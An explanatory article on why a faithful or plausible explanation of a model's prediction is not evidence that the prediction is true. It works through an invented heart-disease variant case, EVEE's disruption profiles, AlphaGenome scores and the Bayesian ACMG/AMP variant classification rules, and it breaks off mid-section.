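# Explanations versus evidence: why a rationale for a model's prediction does not establish that the prediction is true

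## What is the difference between explaining a prediction and giving evidence for it?

An explanation of a model's prediction is an account of why the model made it, given in words or in terms of the model's inputs or the patterns it has learned. Evidence for a prediction is information that changes how probable it is that the prediction is true. A person can have either without the other. The difference matters wherever people act on a model's output, and it is easiest to see in medical genetics, where models now score millions of differences in human DNA and geneticists have agreed on written rules for weighing evidence.

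Consider an invented case. A 38-year-old woman has a thickened heart muscle, and a laboratory looking for the cause in her DNA finds one changed letter in a gene for a protein that makes heart muscle contract. Nobody knows whether this change is harmful. A model scores it at 0.92, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (disease-causing), and labels it "probably pathogenic". The score comes with an explanation that the change disrupts a coiled-coil domain, a stretch where two protein chains wind around each other like the strands of a rope. Her cardiologist finds this sensible, since muscle proteins do contain coiled coils and damage to one could plausibly cause the muscle to fail. Real systems work in much the same way, including the one in Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*.

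### Genes, variants and ClinVar

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for making a protein. A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and the reference sequence that geneticists compare it with. In a missense variant, like the woman's, one DNA letter replaces another, and the cell builds the protein with a different amino acid, or building block, at that position. This swap may wreck the protein or make no difference. Variants that cause disease are called pathogenic, and those that don't are called benign. Most variants have no effect on health, according to MedlinePlus' *Variants and Health*, a guide from the US National Library of Medicine, and a variant is not necessarily harmful just because its gene is linked to a disease.

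Laboratories sort variants into five classes by the probability that they are pathogenic. The NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Variant of uncertain significance (VUS)* gives the thresholds as above 99% for pathogenic, above 90% for likely pathogenic, below 10% for likely benign and below 0.1% for benign. Anything from 10% to 90% is a variant of uncertain significance, and doctors may not change a patient's care because of one. The woman's variant is in this class, and her score of 0.92 is a number on the model's own scale, so it does not by itself put the variant above the 90% threshold. The score can be read as a probability if someone has checked that about 92 in 100 variants with that score are pathogenic. Misclassifying a variant can harm patients. Kelly, Caleshu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation and validation of the ACMG/AMP variant classification framework*, cite a report of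 doctors implanting defibrillators because of a variant wrongly classified as the cause of a heart-rhythm disorder.

ClinVar is the public archive in which laboratories record their classifications. Each record holds the variant, the condition, the class, the submitter's name, a review status and, if the submitter supplied one, a summary of the evidence. The archive's staff do not change classifications or make their own. In July 2026 ClinVar held 4,530,732 variants from 3,441 submitters in 97 countries. In July 2025, over two million variants, 57% of the entries, were of uncertain significance or had conflicting classifications, according to *A comparative survey of functional evidence use in hearing and vision loss* (2026).

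The evidence summaries read much like a model's explanation. One entry in ClinVar's *Genomic variation as it relates to human health* concerns a missense variant in MYH7, the gene for a motor protein of heart muscle. The submitter calls the variant pathogenic and gives a few biological reasons: large population studies have not found it, it lies in a region where missense variants are more often linked to disease, and a different change at the same position is already known to be pathogenic. The submitter also applies criteria for the number of patients who carry the variant and for its inheritance alongside the disease. The sentence about the coiled coil would fit into this summary, but it reports what went on inside a model, while most of the summary reports what people have found in patients, families and populations.

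### Three questions about one variant

Part of the trouble is that "why" is ambiguous. If the cardiologist asks, "Why is this variant pathogenic?", the question could have either of two meanings that the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). Someone who asks an explanation-seeking question accepts that a statement is true and wants to know what accounts for it, as when asking why the planets move in ellipses. Someone who asks a reason-seeking, or epistemic, question wants grounds for believing a statement and doesn't presuppose that it is true, as when a forecaster says a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and a listener asks why.

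The woman's variant is like the hurricane. Nobody has established that the variant is pathogenic, so there is no known pathogenicity to explain. The model is known to have given a score of 0.92, and the explanation accounts for that score. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that the standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to any other scientific phenomenon. In their view, the thing to be explained is the network's output.

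Hempel also held that an adequate explanation of why something is so must offer potential grounds for believing that it is so. This is compatible with the distinction between explanation and evidence, because the thing being explained here is the model's output. A complete account of the model's workings would let a person work out the score of 0.92 without running the model, so it gives grounds for believing that the model produces that score. The doubt, however, was about whether the prediction is true of the woman's heart.

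It helps, then, to ask three separate questions about her variant:

- Why did the model give this score? The answer is an explanation.
- How often is the model right when it gives scores like this? The answer is a track record.
- What has anyone observed about this variant? The answer is case evidence.

Any one of these questions can have an excellent answer while the others have none. Suppose engineers find the pattern in the model's internal activity that responds to coiled coils (called a learned feature). When they switch it off, the score drops from 0.92 to 0.20. When they switch off fifty other features, one at a time, the score barely changes. This explains very well why the model gave the score. But the other questions still have no answer if the model came out last week, nobody has compared its scores with known outcomes, and nobody has seen this variant in a second patient.

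Suppose instead that the user cannot see how the model works, but laboratories have since resolved 1,000 variants that it scored between 0.90 and 0.95, and 800 of them proved pathogenic. The user now has a solid reason to take the next such score seriously, and also knows that a score of 0.92 from this model means a probability nearer to 80% than to 92%. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) draws a related distinction between reliability, which it treats as a matter of using the model across a whole population, and the details of one decision. The other 200 variants were benign, and the user cannot tell from the record alone whether the woman's variant belongs with the 800 or the 200. A good record also doesn't automatically carry over to new settings, since models that perform very well in training can fail in use when the population changes or when they have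 relied on a confounding factor.

Case evidence does not depend on a model. Kelly and colleagues describe an expert panel's rules for classifying variants in MYH7, a gene whose disease-causing variants are mostly missense. The panel asks how many unrelated patients carry a variant, whether affected relatives share it, how rare it is in the general population, and whether animals engineered to carry it show damage. Likelihood ratios determine how far each finding should shift a classification, by comparing how probable the finding is if the variant is pathogenic with how probable it is if the variant is benign. When the panel tried its rules on 60 variants, unpublished data from the participating laboratories changed the class of 12. Those data added information about the variants that a better explanation of a model's reasoning would not have supplied.

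A similar problem arises when researchers use language models to study human choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes between predicting a person's choice, giving an intelligible account of it, and showing that the account reflects why the choice occurred. The paper argues that success at the first two does not show whether the account is an explanation or a rationalization.

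### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be good in two ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Neither definition requires the output to be true.

An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither, and small changes to the invented case produce each combination. If the score depends on the model's coiled-coil feature, the cardiologist's sentence is both faithful and plausible. Suppose instead that the model gives a high score to almost every rare change in this gene, that switching off the coiled-coil feature leaves the score at 0.92, and that a separate text generator, given the gene's name, wrote the sentence about coiled coils. The sentence is still as plausible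 as before, but it is no longer faithful because the score doesn't depend on that feature.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, the score may be high because the changed letter is near the edge of the window of DNA that the model reads. An engineer who reports this has described the model correctly, but no cardiologist will find it a convincing reason to suspect heart disease. An explanation can also be neither faithful nor plausible. An example is "the change disrupts a chlorophyll-binding site", when the protein is from the human heart and the model has no feature for chlorophyll. Whichever of the four explanations is given, the variant could be either pathogenic or benign.

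Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the ones to worry about, and they are common. When language models write out their reasoning before an answer, the text often reads like a logical derivation, but *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers studies in which such text left out factors that had affected the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge believes the explanation is faithful.

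Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness therefore requires checking the explanation against the model itself. One method erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the output changes, which is roughly what the engineers did with the coiled-coil feature. Each test rests on its own assumptions, and different tests can give different results for the same explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg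 therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

### The model and the world

Even a faithful and plausible explanation of a prediction does not by itself establish that the prediction is true, because the explanation is about the model and the prediction is about the world.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use $f$ for the true relation in nature, here between variants and disease. Training produces a model $h^*$ that approximates $f$, and an explanation method $E$ applied to the model produces an explanation $g^* = E(h^*)$. To check reliability, one compares the outputs of $h^*$ with the outcomes that $f$ produces. To check faithfulness, one compares $g^*$ with $h^*$. Because this second comparison does not involve $f$, an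 explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is false. As *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) puts it, "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong." If a family study shows next year that the woman's variant is benign, the prediction will be false, but the explanation will still be correct, because the model did give 0.92 on account of its coiled-coil feature.

The field's use of the word "evidence" can hide this difference. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) defines evidence as any information that comes from a model, and an explanation as that information plus a human interpretation of it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* requires evidence for an explanation, meaning verification that a claim about part of the model is true. Both uses are reasonable, but both refer to evidence about the model, and a doctor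 who hears that an explanation is "evidence-based" could easily think the evidence is about the patient.

A score is not evidence on its own either. The score of 0.92 also comes out of the model, and it too would stay the same if the variant turned out to be benign. Oh and Jin argue that scientists can use a model's outputs as evidence if its predictions have been accurate across a validated population, and that this record of accuracy is what justifies the use, whatever the model's internal organisation. An explanation could also count as evidence if someone measured how often predictions with that kind of explanation prove right.

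An explanation could be evidence for a prediction without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights would help users make better decisions, even though they describe nothing about how the model works. They would help because the kind of highlight correlates with whether the model is right, and somebody has to establish that correlation by checking answers. Nobody has done this for the sentence about the coiled coil.

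Explanations can still be useful. A faithful one can expose a model that relies on the wrong thing, as in the case Rizzo and colleagues retell of an image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow behind them. It can also suggest what to test. The cardiologist's sentence, for example, suggests making the protein with the woman's change and seeing whether the two chains still wind together. Oh and Jin accept this use, provided that support for the hypothesis comes from outside the model.

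Predictions can still be evidence. The MYH7 panel counts agreement between several lines of computational evidence as its weakest grade of evidence for pathogenicity, and it does not ask for an explanation of how any of the programs reached its result.

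## How does a model explain that a variant causes disease?

The sentence about the coiled coil resembles the output of a real system, the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE). Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and the Mayo Clinic released EVEE in April 2026 as a website that gives a pathogenicity score and a written explanation for variants in ClinVar. The dataset behind the site, published as *EVEE* (2026), covers 4,252,870 variants. About 2 million of them are of uncertain significance, so a doctor who looks one up may find no other account of what the variant does.

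EVEE first runs a DNA model called Evo 2 on the sequence with and without the variant. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, then turns the difference into a score. Hundreds of other probes estimate which known biological features the variant disturbs, and a language model writes the results up as an explanation.

### From DNA to a score

Evo 2 comes from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. It was trained on DNA from all domains of life to predict the next letter of a sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. In doing so, it learned patterns such as where genes begin and end and which stretches have stayed the same through evolution. Its training data included no human genetic variation, according to Goodfire, so anything it encodes about a human variant comes from patterns across genomes.

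The simplest way to use Evo 2 is to compare the probability it assigns to a sequence with and without a variant. Harmful changes tend to disappear over evolution, so a variant that makes the sequence much less probable is more likely to be harmful. *Beyond the Black Box* tests this on ACVRL1, a gene behind an inherited disorder of the blood vessels, and reports an AUROC of 0.797. This means Evo 2 ranked a random pathogenic variant as more disruptive than a random benign one about 80% of the time. Only 13 of the 309 variants were on the benign side, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.656 to 0.921.

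EVEE instead uses Evo 2's internal activity, a long list of numbers that the model computes at each position in the DNA. Goodfire runs the model on the reference sequence and the changed one, then subtracts one set of lists from the other. The result is a table $X$ with $T$ rows, one for each position, and $d$ columns, one for each number in the list. This table is far too big for a small classifier, so EVEE has to condense it.

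The usual method is to average each column, but this loses track of which things happen together. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* gives the example of a protein that attaches to an RNA molecule only where a certain sequence motif sits inside a loop. Suppose there are four positions, and one column responds to the motif and another to the loop. If both columns are 1 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, each averages 0.25. If the loop moves to position 4, each column still averages 0.25, although the protein can no longer attach. The product of the two columns does change: its average is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second. EVEE's probe therefore works with averaged products, which form the matrix

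$$C = \frac{1}{T}X^{\top}X.$$

With thousands of columns, $C$ would have millions of entries. The probe first squeezes the columns with two learned matrices, $L$ and $R$, and computes a much smaller grid:

$$M = \frac{1}{T}(XL)^{\top}(XR).$$

Training on ClinVar's classifications adjusts $L$, $R$ and a final classifier until the scores separate pathogenic variants from benign ones. Evo 2 stays fixed. The entries of $M$ have no biological names, so at this stage the model produces a score without an explanation that a cardiologist could understand.

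### How accurate is the score?

*EVEE*, the April 2026 preprint by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, reported an overall AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar. The later version gives the same AUROC on 833,000. For short insertions and deletions, which were not in the probe's training data, the AUROC is 0.991. The preprint also reports that the probe's performance carries over to deep mutational scans, in which a laboratory makes many variants of one gene and measures what each does. The scans covered BRCA1, BRCA2 and TP53, which are linked to cancer, and LDLR, which is linked to high cholesterol.

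An AUROC of 0.997 is very high, but it measures ranking across a mixed collection of variants, and some of those rankings are easy. Suppose that 90% of the pathogenic variants in a test set cut a protein short and 10% leave it unchanged, while the benign variants are split the opposite way. A rule that looks only at the type of change has an AUROC of 0.90, with ties counted as half, but it cannot rank two variants of the same type. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, includes a real example from farm animals. Evo 2's AUROC for separating variants fell from 0.921 to 0.844 once the researchers matched the types of variant before comparing them.

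A probe can also do well by recognising the gene, without learning anything about the particular change, because in some genes nearly every variant with a settled classification is pathogenic. Goodfire, which also has a sister system for proteins called MAPS, tested early versions of its probes on genes left out of their training. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by ching-goodfire, describes this test of 9,841 missense variants in 60 genes. A probe of EVEE's design on a protein model reached an AUROC of 0.9326. Two existing predictors, AlphaMissense (0.9629) and REVEL (0.9486), beat every probe that Goodfire trained for the test, including those on Evo 2.

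The EVEE preprint reports that its probe outperforms protein models. Both results can be right, since they come from different variants and different ways of dividing them. But the woman in the invented case has a missense variant in one gene, so the narrower test is a better guide to her score than 0.997. Performance also varies a good deal between genes, which even the narrower figure doesn't show. In a larger test of MAPS, the median AUROC within a protein was 0.9659, but the AUROC was below 0.8 for 19 of the 161 proteins with at least 20 test variants.

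### The disruption profile

To say what a variant disturbs, EVEE needs a vocabulary. Goodfire takes it from existing annotations of the genome, which mark features such as protein domains and splice sites (the places where a cell cuts out the parts of a gene's transcript that don't code for protein). For each kind of feature, Goodfire trained an annotation probe to recognise it from Evo 2's activity on the reference sequence. Running the same probe on the changed sequence gives a second output, and the disruption is the difference:

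$$\Delta_k = p_k(\text{changed}) - p_k(\text{reference}),$$

where $p_k$ is the output of the probe for feature $k$. The full set of differences is the variant's disruption profile.

Glama's *get_variant_disruptions*, a page in a directory of software tools, reproduces the code that serves these profiles. It covers 325 annotations, including coiled coils, splice sites, 117 types of protein domain and the chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. The code subtracts the reference output from the changed one, drops differences smaller than 0.001, sorts the rest by size and returns the top 15 unless the user asks for another number. For the woman's variant, an invented profile might look like this:

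| Annotation | Reference | Changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coiled coil | 0.91 | 0.34 | −0.57 |
| Helix | 0.88 | 0.61 | −0.27 |
| Splice donor site | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 |

The coiled coil ranks first in the profile, but this does not show that it caused the variant's score of 0.92. The pathogenicity probe and the annotation probes each work from Evo 2's activity separately, and the pathogenicity probe does not take the annotation probes' outputs as inputs. The profile therefore lists other things that changed in that activity, without showing which of them affected the score. The tool's own description encourages readers to infer a cause, since it calls the profile the key to understanding why a variant is predicted pathogenic or benign.

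The gap between the two could be large. *MAPS* (ching-goodfire) reports an attempt to separate pathogenic from benign variants using only a disruption profile for proteins. All 18 named features reached an AUROC of 0.669. A simple probability comparison like the one used on ACVRL1, but with a protein model and no training on labels, reached 0.873 on the same variants. Adding the whole profile to it raised the figure only to 0.879. *MAPS* calls the profile a "lossy explainer" and suggests that it lacked the two things that mainly distinguish pathogenic missense variants, evolutionary constraint and the stability of the folded protein. These results come from an older protein model. EVEE has many more annotations and may lose less information, but the same question applies to it.

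A probe can also detect less than its name suggests. In the same tests on proteins, a probe for active sites (the parts of an enzyme where the chemical reaction happens) had an AUROC of 0.945. A baseline using only the amino acid at each position reached 0.919, because active sites are so often made of the same few amino acids. When a variant swaps one of those amino acids for another, the probe's output can fall sharply whether or not the protein has an active site there. A report that the variant "disrupts an active site" may then add little to the known fact that the amino acid changed. The same baseline did much worse on other features, such as whether a position is buried inside the protein, so changes in the probe outputs for those features are more informative.

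### From the profile to prose

In the last stage, a language model receives the disruption profile, the pathogenicity prediction, basic data about the variant and some background on the gene, and writes an explanation. Goodfire shows a page for a BRCA1 variant with an explanation written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In shyraptor's *evee-personalized*, an unofficial program for downloading the explanations, each one has a summary, a mechanism, a confidence rating and a list headed "key evidence". That heading could mislead a doctor, because much of what the language model can list there consists of shifts in probe outputs.

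The writing model receives the pathogenicity prediction, so its text is not an independent check on the score. If the probe wrongly gives a benign variant a score of 0.92, the writing model receives a prediction of harm and a list of disruptions, and it will probably generate an explanation that connects them. Withholding the score would make the text a better check, but still a weak one, because the disruption profile comes from the same run of Evo 2. An error in how Evo 2 represents the sequence could affect both the score and the profile.

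Goodfire tested the explanations on 154 variants with at least three of ClinVar's four review stars, a level that normally requires review by an expert panel. A language model graded each explanation on its coverage of the mechanism, biological accuracy and specificity. Explanations written with the disruption profile averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those written from the variant's metadata alone. This is decent evidence that the profile adds relevant biology, because noise should have made the explanations worse or left them about the same.

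The test does not show whether an explanation of an uncertain variant is likely to be right. The 154 variants are among the best understood in ClinVar, and a language model may well have been trained on text about them or their close neighbours. Roughly 2 million variants on the site have no such literature. The grades also reveal little about explanations of wrong scores, because a sample of 154 well-reviewed variants would contain very few wrong scores if the probe is as accurate as the preprint reports. The judge also did not grade whether the text describes how the probe arrived at its score, so an explanation could earn five out of five for accurate biology that played no part in the prediction.

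Goodfire describes the predictions as "still hypotheses" that need experimental validation. It says the written explanations are not clinical conclusions and asks for experts to review them.

### Finding features without labels

Annotation probes can detect only features that people have already named. If a variant causes disease through a mechanism missing from the databases, its profile will be blank or will show the closest named feature. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and suggests sparse autoencoders as a complement.

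A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of ingredients. It has a large stock of possible features, and training pushes it to use only a few at any one position:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \quad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Here $a$ is the model's activity at a position, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the pattern that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. The features are numbered but have no biological labels, so researchers then have to work out what each one responds to.

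Researchers usually label a feature by matching it to a known concept. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, built with Goodfire, displays features alongside known genomic concepts across 100 bacterial genomes and ranks them by how well each feature predicts its concept. It measures this with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a feature is active at 100 positions, 80 of them in annotated coiled coils, and the genome has 160 coiled-coil positions. The feature's precision is 80/100, or 0.8, its recall is 80/160, or 0.5, and its F1 score is about 0.62. Researchers might reasonably call this the coiled-coil feature, but it is also active at 20 positions outside any annotated coiled coil. If the woman's variant falls at one of these, the label is a poor guide to what the feature has detected.

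Some features match their concepts much more closely, and Goodfire mentions one for alpha helices, the spiral segments in many proteins. Other names are tentative. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with DNA regions labelled for resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotics, but notes that nobody had independently validated the associations. *GOLF* applies the method to disease variants, looking for the factors behind predictions about one part of myocilin, a protein linked to glaucoma. Only 32 single-residue changes in that part had known labels for comparison.

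A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a chance of finding something new, but every explanation then depends on an extra inference about what a feature represents. With an annotation probe, researchers choose the concept first and can measure how well the probe recognises it. They name an autoencoder's features only after finding them, and they leave the most interesting ones unnamed because those match nothing in the databases.

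### Dividing a score into contributions

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas*, released in September 2026, holds predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. Each change has an AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. The Atlas shows how much categories such as splicing, gene expression and conservation each contributed to the score, so the explanation is numerical and doesn't require a language model to write text.

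Switzerland Omics (2026) describes how the score works. AlphaGenome, a model that takes in DNA and predicts the results of laboratory measurements, makes about 27,000 predictions for each variant, such as a fall in a gene's activity in one type of cell. DeepMind condenses selected predictions into ten features. To these it adds the AlphaMissense score, three indicators of serious damage to a protein, two measures of how well the position has been conserved across species, and two indicators for insertions and deletions, which makes 18 inputs. The raw score is

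$$s = w(x,v)^{\top}x + b(x,v) + w_0^{\top}x + b_0 + o(v),$$

where $x$ holds the 16 biological inputs and $v$ the two indicators for insertions and deletions. The weights $w_0$ are the same for every variant, while a small network generates the weights $w(x,v)$ afresh for each one, so that splicing can count for more in one variant and conservation in another. The terms $b$ and $b_0$ are offsets, and $o(v)$ is an adjustment for insertions and deletions. The released score averages six such models.

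DeepMind trained the score using rarity as a stand-in for harm, not clinical classifications, because variants that damage health tend to stay uncommon. It labelled variants with a population frequency below 0.001 "proxy impactful" and more common ones "proxy neutral". The final AVI score is a rank, where 10 means roughly the top 10% of single-letter variants, 20 the top 1% and 30 the top 0.1%. A score of 20 therefore does not mean a 99% chance of being pathogenic. Fortune (2026) wrote that a score of 10 puts a variant "among the 10% most impactful in the genome", but it means only that the model ranks the variant in the top 10%.

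The contributions are SHAP values, which rest on an idea from game theory for sharing out a joint result. For example, an invented score might have two inputs, splicing and conservation. With neither input known, the average score is 1. Splicing alone raises it to 3, conservation alone raises it to 2, and both together raise it to 5. Splicing adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 2.5. Conservation adds 1 or 2, so its contribution is 1.5. The contributions sum to 4, the difference between the final score of 5 and the average of 1. With more inputs, the method averages over all possible orders or approximates that average.

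Unlike EVEE's disruption profile, this division describes the inputs that produced the score. If splicing has the biggest contribution, the splicing input raised the score more than the others did. That doesn't establish that the variant changes splicing, because the splicing input is itself a prediction by AlphaGenome. A large contribution means that the predicted change made the variant look more like variants that are rare in people. Laboratory experiments have since confirmed a predicted splicing change in DNM1, a gene linked to epilepsy, but most of the 9 billion variants will never be tested this way. DeepMind warns that AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use".

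Contributions are also less specific than prose explanations. An AVI score can't show whether a variant stops a particular protein from binding to DNA, because the score is the same whichever protein is in question. For this reason, *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) describes a system for interpreting single-letter variants that doesn't use the score in its decisions.

### Taking one explanation apart

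Prose can be as specific as its writer likes, so it can easily mix different kinds of claim. The ARGUS paper describes how three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, interpreted a variant near the cancer gene MYC. The models produced confident analyses that mixed well-known biology of the region with claims about the variant itself. None distinguished between a protein being present in a tissue and the protein binding differently because of this single-letter change. This was an informal observation of one variant, and the models did not have EVEE's disruption profiles, but any fluent explanation can mix claims in the same way.

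The remedy is to separate the explanation into individual claims. Suppose the woman's explanation reads: "This variant replaces arginine with proline and is absent from large population databases. It lies in a coiled-coil domain. It disrupts the coiled coil, which prevents the two protein chains from pairing and weakens the heart muscle. It is probably pathogenic." These four sentences contain six claims. The table labels a claim "measured" if someone observed the variant or checked people for it, "looked up" if it comes from an existing record about the gene or protein, and "inferred" if a model produced it.

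| Claim | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The variant replaces arginine with proline | The reference sequence and the genetic code | Looked up |
| It is absent from large population databases | DNA sequencing of many people | Measured |
| It lies in a coiled-coil domain | A protein database | Looked up |
| It disrupts the coiled coil | The fall in an annotation probe's output, from 0.91 to 0.34 | Inferred |
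| The chains fail to pair and the muscle weakens | The language model's general knowledge of coiled coils | Inferred |
| It is probably pathogenic | The pathogenicity probe's score of 0.92 | Inferred |

The cardiologist most wants to know about the inferred claims, which seem more credible because of the claims around them. Coiled coils are well known to hold protein chains together, and a database may well record one at this position, but neither fact shows that this particular change breaks the coil.

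The explanation may also leave out whether a claim is a database record or an inference. If no database records a coiled coil at this position, the language model could still write the same sentence because the annotation probe output 0.91 for the reference sequence. The cardiologist could not tell from the wording that the domain itself was inferred.

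## What counts as evidence that a variant causes disease?

A laboratory classifying the woman's variant would set most of that explanation aside. Its staff would look for specific kinds of evidence, rate the strength of each, and combine the ratings under a set of rules from 2015. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) wrote them jointly with another professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). Those rules graded evidence largely by type, so a laboratory experiment counted for more than a computer prediction. Geneticists have since moved towards measuring how well each source of evidence distinguishes variants known to cause disease from variants known to be harmless. Model scores and experimental results can both count as evidence if they do this well.

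### The ACMG/AMP criteria

The rules contain 28 criteria, some for classifying a variant as pathogenic and others for classifying it as benign. Several concern how common the variant is. If many healthy people carry it, it can hardly be the main cause of a rare and severe disease. Its absence from population databases is only weak evidence that it is pathogenic, because everyone has many rare variants. A single genome contains 40,000 to 250,000 of them, according to teaching slides from the Mayo Clinic (2026).

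Other criteria concern patients and families, including the MYH7 panel's questions about unrelated patients and affected relatives, and whether the variant is new in an affected child whose parents don't carry it. Functional criteria cover experiments on what the variant does to a protein or a cell, and computational criteria cover the scores of prediction programs. Further criteria cover the position of the change within the protein and variants that destroy the gene's product.

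Each criterion is rated supporting, moderate, strong or, for pathogenicity only, very strong. The 2015 rules counted computational predictions only as supporting evidence, and only if all the programs a laboratory consulted agreed. A "well-established" functional assay counted as strong evidence by default. The rules listed which combinations of criteria were enough for each class.

The classification criteria address only the probability that a variant causes a disease, not the probability that it explains the disease in a particular patient. Laner separates the two in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, a set of slides from April 2026. The woman could carry a truly pathogenic variant and still have a thickened heart for another reason, such as years of high blood pressure.

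### From strengths to probabilities

The 2015 rules put no numbers on "moderate" or "strong". In 2018 Sean Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the combinations nearly all make sense as an application of Bayes' theorem, in which each finding multiplies the odds that the variant is pathogenic:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \cdots$$

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each $LR$ is the likelihood ratio for one finding, which is the probability of that finding if the variant is pathogenic divided by its probability if the variant is benign. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a finding that favours benign has a ratio below 1.

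Laner gives the ratios as 2.08 for supporting evidence, 4.33 for moderate, 18.7 for strong and 350 for very strong. Each is the square of the one before, apart from rounding, so two supporting findings count as much as one moderate finding, and two moderate findings count as much as one strong finding. Laboratories can therefore add points instead of multiplying ratios, giving 1 point for supporting evidence, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong, and negative points for evidence against the variant causing disease.

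The calculation needs a prior, the probability before anyone considers the evidence. Tavtigian's group used 10%, based on clinical experience. From that starting point the results are:

| Evidence for pathogenicity | Points | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| One supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 19% |
| One moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 32% |
| One strong | 4 | 18.7 | 68% |
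| One strong, one supporting | 5 | 38.9 | 81% |
| One strong, one moderate | 6 | 81 | 90% |
| One very strong | 8 | 350 | 97% |
| One very strong, one moderate | 10 | 1,514 | 99.4% |

For example, the ratios for one strong and one moderate finding multiply to about 81. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 by 81 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%, which is the threshold for likely pathogenic.

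The woman's variant is absent from population databases, which counts as one supporting criterion under current guidance and raises the probability that it is pathogenic from 10% to 19%. The remark about coiled coils and the score of 0.92 add nothing yet, because nobody has worked out a likelihood ratio for either. If somebody did so for the score and found that it counted as strong evidence, the total would be 5 points and the probability 81%, and the variant would still be of uncertain significance. Moderate experimental evidence that the variant is pathogenic would then bring it to 7 points and 95%, which is classified as likely pathogenic. If the experiment pointed towards benign at the same strength, the total would drop to 3 points and the probability to 50%.

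A variant with only a point or two is much more likely to turn out harmless than harmful. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) report in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* that 75% to 95% of the uncertain variants that laboratories reclassify move towards benign. They also note that 78% of the variants in ClinVar were each submitted by only one laboratory, which suggests that most of them have turned up in only one person. Such variants may have no evidence from other patients, so predictions and experiments matter more.

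The arithmetic has two weak points. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent given whether the variant is pathogenic, so a fact used for two criteria counts twice. The result also depends on the prior. If the true prior were 4.41% instead of 10%, a strong and a moderate finding with the same ratios would give a 79% probability that the variant is pathogenic, well below the threshold for "likely pathogenic".

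### How a score earns a strength

In the invented track record from earlier, 800 of 1,000 variants with scores like the woman's proved pathogenic. Whether her variant therefore has an 80% probability of being pathogenic depends on how common pathogenic variants were in the test collection. Suppose they made up half of it. The odds were then 1 to 1 in the whole collection and 4 to 1 among variants with this score, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 4, just short of moderate evidence. Applied to a prior of 10%, that ratio gives her variant a probability of 31%. If only 10% of the collection had been pathogenic, the same 800 out of 1,000 would give a ratio of 36, which is comfortably strong evidence, and the probability for her variant would be 80%.

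Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues made this correction for 13 prediction programs in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (2022). They worked with the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium that refines the ACMG/AMP rules. They assembled 11,834 missense variants with settled classifications from 1,914 genes in ClinVar. Where training lists were available, they left out variants used to train the programs, because testing a program on its training data can overstate its accuracy. ClinVar has a much higher share of pathogenic variants than the population does, so they also used a large population database to estimate the share among rare variants in disease genes, which came to 4.41%.

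For each possible score, they looked at a narrow window of classified variants with similar scores, at least 100 of them, and compared how densely pathogenic and benign variants fell there. This local ratio is

$$lr^{+}(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{pathogenic})}{p(s \mid \text{benign})}.$$

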